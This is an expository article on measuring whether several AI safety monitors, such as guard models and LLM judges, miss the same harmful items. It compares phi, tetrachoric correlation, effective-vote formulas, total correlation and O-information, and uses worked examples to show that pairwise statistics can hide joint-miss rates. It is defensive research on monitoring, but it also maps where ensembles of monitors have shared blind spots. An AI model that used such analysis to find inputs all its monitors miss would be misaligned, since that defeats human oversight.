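# Total correlation and joint misses among AI safety monitors

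## Monitors, joint misses and what pairwise correlation reports

An AI monitor is a model or a set of rules that judges whether an input, an output or an action is harmful. The input might be a user's request to a chatbot, and the action a command that an AI agent is about to run. Some monitors are small classifiers trained for the purpose (safety classifiers, or guard models), some are large language models prompted to act as judges, and some are keyword filters. All of them make mistakes, so developers often run several together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much an extra monitor adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the others. One candidate for measuring this overlap is total correlation, a measure from information theory that compares the uncertainty of several variables taken separately with their uncertainty taken together.

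A system can combine its monitors' verdicts by blocking an item if any monitor flags it, or only if a majority do. If the monitors give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the system can average the scores and block any item whose average is above a threshold.

If three monitors each miss 5% of harmful items and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the harmful items, which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. The any-flag rule lets through only those items. A majority vote lets through every item that at least two monitors miss, which is about 0.7%. But the any-flag rule raises more false alarms. If each monitor also wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, again independently, the any-flag rule flags about 14% of them.

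These figures depend heavily on independence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a starker example with techniques for making AI systems safe. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability rises to one in ten, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

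### Misses that coincide

A miss is a harmful item that a monitor passes. Each harmful item has a miss pattern, a row of digits with a 1 for each monitor that missed it and a 0 for each that caught it. With three monitors, 010 means that only the second missed the item, and 111 means that all three did. The joint-miss rate is the share of harmful items that every monitor in the set misses. The joint-miss ratio is that rate divided by the product of the monitors' separate miss rates, and it equals 1 if the misses are independent.

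Monitors sometimes miss the same input because they share a cause of failure, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Identical copies are the extreme case. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that identical copies of a program, given the same inputs, all fail together whenever an input triggers a design fault. Three monitors fine-tuned from one base model may well share some faults, even though they are not identical copies.

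Monitors with no fault in common can also miss the same items, because some items are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled this effect in programs that separate teams write to one specification. They treat each program as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might write, and let θ(x) be the share of that population that fails on input x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this exceeds the product of the two average failure rates by the variance of θ. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if θ is the same for every input, meaning that every input is equally hard.

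The same algebra applies to monitors. Suppose three monitors are tested on 10,000 harmful items. Each monitor misses 1% of the 9,000 easy items and 41% of the 1,000 hard ones, so it still misses 5% overall. Within each group, the monitors err independently. Any two monitors share 169 misses on average, compared with 25 if their errors were independent overall. All three miss about 69 items, compared with 1.25 under overall independence, so the joint-miss ratio is 55. A majority vote misses 3.7% of the harmful items, instead of 0.7% under overall independence.

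Shared difficulty of this kind and common-mode failure both produce an excess of 111s, and a developer often can't distinguish them from miss patterns alone. The difference still matters, because replacing one of the monitors may fix a common fault, but an item that is hard for every available monitor will probably be hard for the replacement too.

### Why only harmful items count

All the rates above are shares of harmful items, and dependence between misses should be measured on those items alone. Consider two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful items, wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and err independently within each class. On a test set that is half harmful, their verdicts correlate at 0.81. They agree because both are usually right, so this correlation rises with their accuracy and is not evidence of a shared blind spot.

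Correlating errors instead of verdicts removes much but not all of the problem. If two monitors each miss 30% of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, most of their errors fall on harmful items. In a set that is half harmful, their errors then correlate at 0.16, even if they are independent within each half. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), which models repeated verdicts from a single language model, therefore defines correlation within each true class. Restricting the data to harmful items does not remove shared difficulty. The excess of joint misses in the 10,000-item example arises entirely among harmful items and is a real weakness of that set of monitors.

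### Phi and its ceiling

The usual summary for a pair of monitors is the phi coefficient, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on 0s and 1s. It needs only a two-by-two table. For any two monitors in the example above, the expected counts are:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 169 | 331 | 500 |
| **A catches** | 331 | 9,169 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

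Write p_A and p_B for the two miss rates and p_AB for the share of harmful items that both monitors miss. Then

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

For this pair, φ is (0.0169 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or 0.30. The monitors share nearly seven times as many misses as they would if their misses were independent, even though most people would call a correlation of 0.30 modest. For two monitors with the same miss rate p, this ratio is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p, so the same φ means a higher ratio when the monitors miss less often. At a miss rate of 1%, it would be about 31.

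Phi also cannot reach 1 when two monitors have different miss rates, because it equals 1 only if they miss exactly the same items. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, gives the maximum as √(p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A))), where A has the lower miss rate. Say A misses 5% of harmful items and B misses 20%, including every item that A misses. B then adds nothing under the any-flag rule, because it catches no item that A misses, but phi is only 0.46.

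Analysts can correct for this by dividing phi by its maximum. Warrens (2008), in *On Association Coefficients for 2 × 2 Tables*, shows that phi, Cohen's kappa and a family of related coefficients all become Loevinger's H when rescaled so that independence is 0 and the maximum is 1. For the useless monitor B, H is 1.

Phi's floor can also mislead. Littlewood and colleagues note that designers would like versions that are strong where the others are weak, which is even better than independence. Two monitors that each miss 5% of items and never miss the same one achieve this as fully as any pair can, yet their phi is −0.05, which looks like no relation.

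The tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson proposed in 1900, treats each 0 or 1 as the result of cutting a hidden continuous score at a threshold, much as a monitor might turn a suspicion score into a verdict. It is the correlation between the two hidden scores that would reproduce the table, assuming the scores jointly follow a normal distribution. For the table above it is about 0.64, roughly twice phi. Pearson's data on vaccination and recovery from smallpox show a similar gap, with a tetrachoric correlation of 0.6 and a phi of 0.3.

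The choice between the two coefficients matters less than it might seem from these numbers. Ekström proves that, for given miss rates, each coefficient determines the other, and that both are zero exactly when the two variables are independent. But the tetrachoric correlation is unreliable when misses are rare and test sets are small. If no item in the sample gets past both monitors, it comes out at −1. Two independent monitors with 5% miss rates, tested on 200 harmful items, have about a 60% chance of producing that result, and a careless developer could mistake them for perfect complements.

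### Majority votes and effective votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of the other voters, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, liken the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

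They also explain that the independence premise usually fails because voters who never influence one another may still share evidence, concepts or surroundings, and any such common cause correlates their errors. Monitors that all read the same cleverly disguised request similarly share a cause of error, even if none sees another's verdict.

One repair is to condition on the common causes, since the monitors may err independently among requests with the same disguise. But the other premise may then fail, because each monitor may be wrong more often than right against the best disguises. If each of three independent monitors misses 60% of such requests, a majority vote misses about 65%, and adding more monitors of the same quality makes the vote worse.

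To put a number on what correlation costs, researchers often borrow a formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish used for clustered samples. With k votes and an average pairwise correlation r, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of votes from the variance of their average. If each vote has variance p(1 − p) and each pair of votes has covariance r·p(1 − p), the average of k votes has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. In the running example, three monitors with r = 0.30 amount to about 1.9 votes. Adding monitors with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, or about 3.3.

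In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine language models and found that they provided only two effective votes. Repeated ratings from one model can provide even less independent information. Zhang and Martinez found that, on the balanced half of their benchmark, ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

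*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes the average of standardized errors, and that it applies directly to raw error rates only if all the judges' errors have equal variance. The formula also concerns averages, whereas the any-flag rule fails only when every monitor misses at once. Treating the three monitors as 1.9 independent ones gives a joint-miss rate of 0.05 raised to the power 1.9, a little under 0.4%, but the true rate in the example is about 0.7%.

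A deeper limitation is that Kish's formula uses only pairwise correlations. With the same 5% miss rates and 169 shared misses for each pair, the number of items that all three monitors miss could be anywhere from 0 to 169. As that number rises from 0 to 169, the number that a majority vote misses falls from 507 to 169. Phi is 0.30 and the effective number of votes is 1.9 in every case. Eckhardt and Lee raised a related concern about an earlier model of redundant software, which calculated the probability of larger joint failures from pairwise ones. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture failures whose likelihood varies from input to input.

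Researchers have nonetheless selected members of monitor ensembles for low pairwise correlation. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the joint-miss rate varies in practice among ensembles with the same pairwise correlations. Two questions follow from this. The first is how to measure whether several monitors miss the same things. The second is whether total correlation, which is calculated across all the monitors at once, reveals joint misses that pairwise correlations and vote-counting do not reveal.

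## How total correlation and related measures are defined

The building block of total correlation is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A monitor that misses half of the harmful items has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. A monitor that misses 5% has an entropy of 0.29 bits, because "catch" is nearly always the right guess. The same formula gives the joint entropy of several monitors when it is applied to the probabilities of their miss patterns. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns for n monitors, so three monitors have eight.

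If the monitors err independently, their joint entropy equals the sum of their separate entropies. Any dependence makes the joint entropy smaller, because one monitor's result then helps to predict another's. Total correlation is the size of this shortfall:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Entropy is the smallest average number of bits per item needed to store the results, so total correlation is the number of bits per item saved by compressing the monitors' results together instead of separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 harmful items, three separate files, one for each monitor, would need about 8,590 bits, but a single file of miss patterns would need about 7,700. The saving is 890 bits, or 0.089 bits per item.

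The same quantity has a second form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of log₂(P/Q), and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. As Schneidman, Still and colleagues (2003), in *Network information and connected correlations*, write it, total correlation is the divergence of the actual joint distribution from the one that independence predicts, which is the product of the separate ("marginal") distributions:

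TC = Σ p(x₁, …, xₙ) log₂ [p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) … p(xₙ))].

The sum has one term for each miss pattern, so three monitors give eight terms. Joint misses supply only one of these, the term for the pattern 111, where the fraction inside the logarithm is the joint-miss ratio. Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero only if all the variables are independent.

*Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2012) credits total correlation to Satosi Watanabe, who published it in 1960. It credits William McGill with the first attempt to quantify a relationship among three variables, in 1954. Schneidman and colleagues cite both men for the difference between separate and joint entropies. Many papers call total correlation "multi-information" or "integration".

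### The chain rule and the maximum

For two variables, total correlation is the same as mutual information, I(X₁; X₂), the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For more variables it is a sum of mutual informations, which Timme and colleagues write as

TC = I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁, X₂; X₃) + … + I(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁; Xₙ).

Each term is the information that the monitors already in the set give about the next one. In the 10,000-item example, the first monitor gives 0.033 bits of information about the second, and those two together give 0.056 bits about the third. None of the terms can be negative, so adding a monitor never lowers the total. Raw totals in bits are therefore not a fair way to compare a set of three monitors with a set of ten.

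According to *Total Correlation*, a documentation page for the information-theory software library dit, the total correlation of two groups of variables together is the sum of the total correlations within each group and the mutual information between them. A developer could use this to separate the dependence among input filters, and among output filters, from the dependence between the two layers.

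Total correlation is at most the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus the largest of those entropies. It reaches this limit when one variable determines all the others, as with identical copies. For n copies of a monitor that misses half the items, the limit is n − 1 bits. No set of n yes-or-no variables can exceed this value, and *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization* (2019) shows that only variables with uniform marginals can reach it, which means each monitor must miss exactly half the items. Three identical monitors that each miss 5% of harmful items have a total correlation of 0.57 bits.

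Analysts can normalize total correlation by dividing it by a maximum, but they must choose which maximum to use. Dividing by the limit for the observed miss rates gives the three identical 5% monitors a score of 1. Dividing by n − 1 gives them 0.29, which a reader could easily mistake for weak dependence. Even with the first choice, two monitors with different miss rates generally can't reach the maximum, a problem phi also has. In the earlier example, where monitor B misses everything A misses and more, the two share 0.12 bits and the limit is 0.29, so the normalized value is only 0.43.

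### Three monitors with a parity rule

Suppose three monitors each miss half of the harmful items, and an odd number of monitors miss each item. The possible miss patterns are 100, 010, 001 and 111, and each occurs for 25% of items. Any two monitors both miss 25% of items, the rate expected under independence, so phi is zero for every pair.

Now suppose that the number of misses per item is always even. The patterns are 000, 110, 101 and 011, again with 25% each. Every monitor still misses half the items and every pair misses 25% together, so the two-by-two tables are identical to those of the odd set. But all three monitors miss together on 25% of items in the odd set and on none in the even set. If the monitors were independent, this would happen on 12.5% of items. Kish's formula gives three effective votes for both sets.

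Total correlation does detect the dependence. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy of the four equally likely patterns is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. In the chain rule, the first term is zero because each pair of monitors is independent, and the second is 1 bit because any two monitors together determine the third.

Total correlation is 1 bit for both sets, so an analyst who knows only that value cannot tell whether the monitors miss a quarter of the items together or never do. The values match because total correlation is defined using entropy, which depends on how probable the patterns are, not on which patterns they are. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), a review of dependence among three or more variables, points out that total correlation stays the same under any invertible relabeling of the separate variables. Swapping the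 labels "miss" and "catch" is such a relabeling, and it turns the odd set into the even one.

Which of the two sets is worse depends on the rule for combining the monitors' verdicts. Under the any-flag rule, the odd set misses 25% of harmful items and the even set misses none. Under a majority vote, the odd set still misses 25%, but the even set misses 75%. A developer would need to know the miss patterns and choose a combining rule before preferring either set.

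The example is artificial. It restates the exclusive-or function of computer logic, and developers don't deploy monitors that miss half of everything. Monitors with miss rates near 5% can have far less than 1 bit of dependence that doesn't show up when they are compared in pairs.

### Separating what the pairs explain

Total correlation includes both pairwise and higher-order dependence, and as Timme and colleagues point out, it does not separate the levels. A high total correlation is therefore not by itself evidence of higher-order dependence. For example, three identical monitors that each miss half the items have a total correlation of 2 bits, twice that of either parity set, but pairwise measures capture their dependence fully, since phi is 1 for every pair.

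Schneidman and colleagues use a quantity they call connected information to separate pairwise dependence from dependence that involves more than two monitors. For three monitors, the calculation starts with a two-by-two table for each pair. Many distributions over the eight miss patterns may agree with those tables. The analyst picks the one with the highest entropy because it contains no structure beyond what the tables require. Any lower entropy in the real data must then come from dependence that the pairwise tables do not determine.

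The maximum-entropy distribution has no simple formula in terms of the tables, and a computer normally finds it by numerical fitting. For three monitors, though, there is an easy check. If every pattern has some probability, the fitted probabilities satisfy

p₁₁₁ p₁₀₀ p₀₁₀ p₀₀₁ = p₁₁₀ p₁₀₁ p₀₁₁ p₀₀₀.

In the fitted distribution, the odds ratio between any two monitors' misses is the same whether the third monitor misses the item or catches it. The third-order connected information is the entropy of this fitted distribution minus the entropy of the real one. The pairs account for the rest of the total correlation, which is the second-order part. With more monitors, the analyst can also match all triples, then all groups of four, and the contributions from each order always add up to the total correlation. Schneidman and colleagues relate their method to work by the mathematician Shun-ichi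 Amari, who in 2001 described such maximum-entropy fits geometrically, as orthogonal projections of the real distribution.

For the parity sets, the pair tables are those of independent monitors, so the fitted distribution gives all eight patterns equal probability. Its entropy is 3 bits and the real entropy is 2, so the entire bit of total correlation is third-order. For the identical monitors, the pair tables rule out every pattern except 000 and 111, so the fit reproduces the data exactly and the third-order part is zero.

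Most real sets of monitors probably fall in between. In the 10,000-item example, the fit predicts that all three monitors will miss about 107 items, but they actually miss 69. The pairs account for about 0.082 of the 0.089 bits of total correlation. *Pairwise Network Information and Nonlinear Correlations* (2016) expresses such a result as a fraction, here about 92%.

The leftover part does not necessarily reflect an interaction among the monitors. In this example, the monitors err independently once the difficulty of the item is known, and the 0.007 bits appear only because difficulty is not among the variables. Schneidman and colleagues give several examples in which an unobserved variable creates a three-way effect among the observed ones or makes three-way interactions look pairwise. They also find that random noise can add a three-way component to a purely pairwise relationship.

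A good fit to the pairwise statistics is not evidence that the remaining higher-order dependence is small. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) fitted pairwise maximum-entropy models to random distributions over three, six and nine variables. On average, the models matched each mean and covariance to within 1%, but they underestimated the higher-order structure, and the gap widened as the number of variables grew.

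### Interaction information, dual total correlation and O-information

Researchers have proposed several other measures for three or more variables. The oldest is McGill's interaction information. In the sign convention of Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, it is, for three variables,

I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | X₃),

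where the second term is the mutual information between the first two variables once the third is known. A positive value means that the variables mostly repeat one another's information (redundancy). A negative value means that some information appears only when an observer sees several variables together (synergy). Identical monitors score +1 and both parity sets score −1. Timme and colleagues, like McGill, subtract in the other order, so readers have to check the convention before interpreting a sign. With four or more variables the measure no longer reflects the balance between redundancy and synergy, according to Rosas and colleagues.

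Dual total correlation, which Te Sun Han introduced in the 1970s, is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that belongs to each variable alone:

DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

Rosas and colleagues interpret total correlation as the strength of the constraints that link the variables, and dual total correlation as the amount of randomness they share. The parity sets are subject to one constraint, the parity rule, which excludes half of the eight patterns and so accounts for 1 bit of total correlation. Each monitor's result follows from the other two, so all 2 bits of joint entropy are shared. Identical monitors are subject to two constraints, since the second and third must each match the first, but they share only 1 bit of randomness.

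The O-information is TC − DTC. It is zero for two variables and equals the interaction information, in the convention above, for three. For larger sets, Rosas and colleagues call a system redundancy-dominated if the O-information is positive and synergy-dominated if it is negative.

The table compares these measures for five sets of three monitors. In the "nested" set, the first two monitors each miss half the items, independently of each other, and the third misses an item only if both of the others do. All information values are in bits.

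| Set of monitors | Joint-miss rate | Joint-miss ratio | TC | From pairs | Left over | DTC | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd parity | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Even parity | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Nested | 25% | 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | −0.19 |
| Identical | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

A negative O-information does not establish higher-order dependence in the sense used here. The nested set has an O-information of −0.19, even though its pair tables determine the whole distribution. Schneidman and colleagues make the same objection to positive values, which arise in systems whose interactions are all pairwise. The O-information is useful for describing the balance between redundancy and synergy, but measuring the dependence that pairs leave out requires connected information.

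Liardi and colleagues also prove that the average O-information of binary distributions chosen uniformly at random falls without limit as the number of variables grows. This is weak evidence that large sets of monitors are highly synergistic, because monitors are not random distributions and a common cause tends to raise the O-information. If difficulty is the only thing that links the monitors' misses, and an analyst includes it as one more variable, the O-information equals the total correlation among the monitors, which cannot be negative.

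Redundancy and synergy can also be present at the same time and cancel in interaction information. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition to measure them separately. It divides the information that several sources give about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. If the third monitor in the nested set is the target, the decomposition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, while interaction information gives only the difference of 0.19. Timme and colleagues describe a problem with how Williams and Beer define redundancy, using two independent fair coins and a target that records both results. The measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy to the coins, even though they have nothing in common, because it compares how much each coin reveals about every state of the target, not whether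 they reveal the same thing. Other researchers have proposed different definitions of redundancy, but none is generally accepted. The number of terms also grows extremely fast as sources are added, and three sources already produce 18. When misses are studied on a test set of harmful items, the obvious target, whether the item is harmful, never varies, so every part of the decomposition is zero. Total correlation still measures the dependence among the monitors in that case.

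### What classifier-ensemble theory made of these measures

Machine-learning researchers took up these measures to explain why combining classifiers works. They had long agreed that the members of an ensemble should be diverse, without agreeing on what diversity was. Brown (2009), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Multiple Classifier Systems*, started from the information that the classifiers' outputs jointly give about the true class, Y. For two classifiers it is

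I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Y).

Brown calls the first two terms relevancy, the third redundancy and the last conditional redundancy. With more classifiers, there is a redundancy term for every subset of two or more. Ten classifiers have 45 pairs but 1,013 such subsets. Brown concluded that pairwise measures capture only the low-order part of diversity.

Information about the class is a stand-in for accuracy, because the error rate of a majority vote does not divide neatly into accuracy and diversity. This information only gives bounds on the best possible error rate. In Brown's example, 0.4 bits of remaining uncertainty about the class put that rate between 7.9% and 20%.

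Brown also considered only pairs of classifiers in the experiments, which compared two standard ways of building ensembles, AdaBoost and bagging, on a breast-cancer dataset. AdaBoost reduced the pairwise redundancy among its classifiers and bagging did not, which is consistent with AdaBoost's better test results. In the slides for the work, Brown calls the higher-order terms "intractable", since they require the full joint distribution of all the classifiers.

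Leaving out the higher-order terms can produce badly wrong answers. Suppose three monitors each err on 5% of harmful and 5% of harmless items, independently within each class, on a test set that is half harmful. Each verdict gives 0.714 bits of information about the class, and each pair of verdicts shares 0.547 bits. The pairwise version of the formula gives 3 × 0.714 − 3 × 0.547, or 0.50 bits, for the whole set of monitors. This is less than one monitor provides alone, and the true value is 0.96 bits.

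Total correlation avoids the long list of subsets. Schneidman and colleagues, who were studying how groups of neurons respond to a stimulus, showed that the joint information is

I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) − TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) + TC(X₁, …, Xₙ | Y).

The last term is the total correlation within each class, averaged over the classes. For the three monitors above, this term is zero, the total correlation among their verdicts is 1.18 bits, and the formula gives the correct 0.96. In *Multi-information Ensemble Diversity*, Zhou and Li (2010) applied multi-information to classifier ensembles. They showed that diversity in this sense decomposes over the individual classifiers and offered an approximation for estimating it.

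The harmful-item part of the term for dependence within each class is the total correlation among misses. The term has a plus sign, and Brown inferred that ensembles need strong correlations within each class. But shared misses can lower the monitors' joint information, because they also raise the redundancy being subtracted. If two of the 5% monitors go from independent errors to identical ones, the within-class term rises from 0 to 0.29 bits, while the redundancy rises from 0.55 to 1 bit. Their joint information therefore falls from 0.88 to 0.71 bits. The within-class term also rises if the monitors miss the same items less often than they would with independent errors, and that kind of dependence does help.

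Later work on neural networks did the opposite of what Brown advised. Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, trained the members of an ensemble to reduce the information that their internal features share within a class, because they held that irrelevant shared details cause simultaneous errors. On an image-recognition benchmark, five networks trained this way were as accurate as seven trained independently. Rame and Cord kept only pairwise terms, for simplicity. *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) argues that terms of third order and above are small in most practical ensembles, especially if the members are only weakly dependent. On a mixed test set, however, the verdicts of accurate monitors are strongly correlated, which is why the pairwise formula failed in the example above.

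Brown later co-wrote *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023), which defines diversity differently, starting from the loss that an ensemble is meant to minimize. For squared error, cross-entropy and several other losses, Wood and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals the members' average bias plus their average variance minus a diversity term, which measures disagreement and does not depend on the true labels. Changes that increase diversity can also increase bias or variance, so they argue for managing this trade-off instead of maximizing diversity. No such additive formula is available when the loss is a count of wrong answers, and the effect of diversity then depends on the labels. This case includes monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts, so the same amount of disagreement can help on some items and hurt on others.

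## What the mathematics says about total correlation and joint misses

Three monitors have eight possible miss patterns, and because the probabilities of these patterns add up to 1, seven are free to vary. The three individual miss rates and the three rates at which pairs miss together supply six constraints, which leaves one number undetermined. The number left undetermined grows quickly as monitors are added. Ten monitors have 1,023 free probabilities, but their individual and pairwise rates supply only 55 constraints.

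A short proof shows that the undetermined number can be the joint-miss rate. If all eight patterns for three monitors have some probability, we can add a small positive number δ to the probabilities of 111, 100, 010 and 001, and subtract it from those of 110, 101, 011 and 000. The probabilities still add up to 1. Each entry in a pair table is the sum of the probabilities of two patterns that differ only in the remaining monitor's result. For example, the first two monitors both miss on 111 and on 110. One of the two patterns has an odd number of misses and the other an even number, so one gains δ and the other loses it. The pair tables therefore stay the same, as do the miss rates, phi, the tetrachoric correlation and Kish's effective number of votes, but the joint-miss rate, which is the probability of 111, rises by δ.

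The result is classical. Statisticians call the set of joint distributions with given margins a Fréchet class, and *Characterization of multi-way binary tables with uniform margins and fixed correlations* (2026) describes all the distributions in such a class that have given pairwise correlations, for three or more yes-or-no variables. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, restates the result for panels of language models that answer questions. There, a joint miss is a question that every model gets wrong. Chen claims no novelty for the mathematics, and the proof uses the two parity sets from the previous section. No formula based only on pairwise correlations can therefore recover the joint-miss rate.

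Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, works out exactly how much the pairs leave open. Li studied AI agents that analyze network traffic in several steps, but the formula holds for any three events. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the miss rates, q₁₂, q₁₃ and q₂₃ for the rates at which pairs miss together, and t for the joint-miss rate. Then t can be as low as

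max{0, q₁₂ + q₁₃ − p₁, q₁₂ + q₂₃ − p₂, q₁₃ + q₂₃ − p₃}

and as high as

min{q₁₂, q₁₃, q₂₃, 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) + (q₁₂ + q₁₃ + q₂₃)}.

These limits come from the requirement that no pattern has a negative probability, and every value between the limits is possible. For larger sets, a computer can find them by linear programming.

Sometimes no value of t works. *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of three variables that each equal 1 half the time, with no two ever equal to 1 together. Any two variables can behave this way, but three cannot, because their 1s would have to fill 150% of the cases. A developer who collects pairwise correlations from separate test sets could get a combination that no set of monitors can have.

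### Two panels with the same pair tables

An example with realistic miss rates shows what the pairs can hide. In panel A, a shared cause makes all three monitors miss 1% of harmful items. It might be a disguise that none of them can see through. On the other 99% of items they miss independently, each with probability 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, which brings every miss rate to 5%. Chen analyzes the same model under the name "common-shock mixture". If the shared cause affects a share π of items and each monitor misses a share a of the rest, then m monitors all miss

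π + (1 − π)aᵐ

of the items. In panel A this is 1.16% for two monitors and 1.01% for three.

Reliability engineers have long used such models. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) mentions the Marshall–Olkin distribution, in which a shock can disable several parts of a system at once. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions a simpler tool, the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In panel A, the beta factor is 1% out of 5%, or 0.2.

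Panel B has the same pair tables as panel A, but its three monitors never all miss the same item. Applying the proof above to panel A with δ = −1.01% produces panel B. Something close to panel B could arise if each pair of monitors shared a blind spot that the third did not have. For example, one pair might have the same base model, and a different pair might have learned from the same labels.

| | Independent | Panel A | Panel B |
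|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor misses | 85.74% | 87.48% | 88.48% |
| Exactly one misses | 13.54% | 11.05% | 8.03% |
| Exactly two miss | 0.71% | 0.47% | 3.48% |
| All three miss | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0% |
| Phi, for every pair | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Effective votes | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Total correlation (bits) | 0 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| O-information (bits) | 0 | −0.008 | −0.013 |

Li's formula allows the joint-miss rate to be anywhere from 0 to 1.16% for these pair tables. Panel B is at the bottom of that range and panel A is near the top.

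Under the any-flag rule, panel A misses 1.01% of harmful items, about 80 times the rate for independent monitors, and panel B misses none. Under a majority vote, panel A does better, missing 1.5% against panel B's 3.5%. This follows from the proof. Moving δ into 111, the pattern where all three monitors miss, takes 3δ away from the patterns with exactly two misses, so the majority-vote miss rate falls by 2δ. If the system blocks an item only when all three monitors flag it, panel A is worse again, missing 12.5% against panel B's 11.5%.

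Positive dependence among monitors can hurt or help, depending on how the system combines their flags. Li proves a result about "associated" variables, meaning that any two quantities that never fall as the misses increase have a covariance of at least zero. Associated monitors all miss the same item at least as often as independent ones would, which is bad under the any-flag rule. However, the chance that at least one of them misses is no higher than under independence, which helps if every monitor has to flag an item before the system blocks it. For two events with 5% failure rates and a correlation of 0.298, Li calculates that the chance of both failing is 6.7 times what independence predicts, while the chance of at least one failing is 15% lower.

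Panel A's misses are associated, because a shared cause can only add misses. Panel B's misses aren't associated, even though phi is positive for every pair, because its monitors all miss together less often than independent monitors would. As Li notes, positive pairwise correlations don't establish association. A developer who knows only that every pairwise correlation is positive therefore can't tell whether joint misses are more or less frequent than under independence.

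### Total correlation is higher in the panel with no joint misses

Total correlation is 0.054 bits in panel A and 0.060 bits in panel B. Panel B also misses more under a majority vote, so total correlation ranks the panels correctly for that rule. Under the any-flag rule, the ranking is misleading because panel B misses nothing.

Separating out the dependence that the pairs explain does not show whether joint misses are more or less frequent than the pairs predict. The method of Schneidman and colleagues attributes 0.040 bits to the pairs in both panels and leaves about 0.014 bits of third-order dependence in panel A and 0.019 in panel B. The maximum-entropy distribution that fits the pair tables has a joint-miss rate of 0.56%. Panel A's rate is higher and panel B's is lower, but the third-order part is positive in both because it measures only how far the real distribution is from the fitted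 one.

With the pair tables held fixed, total correlation is therefore lowest, at 0.040 bits, when the joint-miss rate is 0.56%. It rises to 0.060 bits as the joint-miss rate falls to zero, and to 0.072 bits as the rate climbs to its maximum of 1.16%. On the way up to that maximum, it equals panel B's value again at a joint-miss rate of about 1.07%. Two panels can thus have the same pair tables and total correlation when one jointly misses more than 1% of harmful items and the other jointly misses none. The parity sets showed this at miss rates of 50%, and it is also true at 5%.

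The O-information does no better. In panel A it is about −0.008 bits, though one might expect a shared cause to make it positive, since Rosas and colleagues associate positive values with redundancy. For three variables, the O-information is the sum of the three pairwise mutual informations minus the total correlation. Here each pair shares 0.015 bits, for a sum of 0.046, which is less than the total correlation of 0.054.

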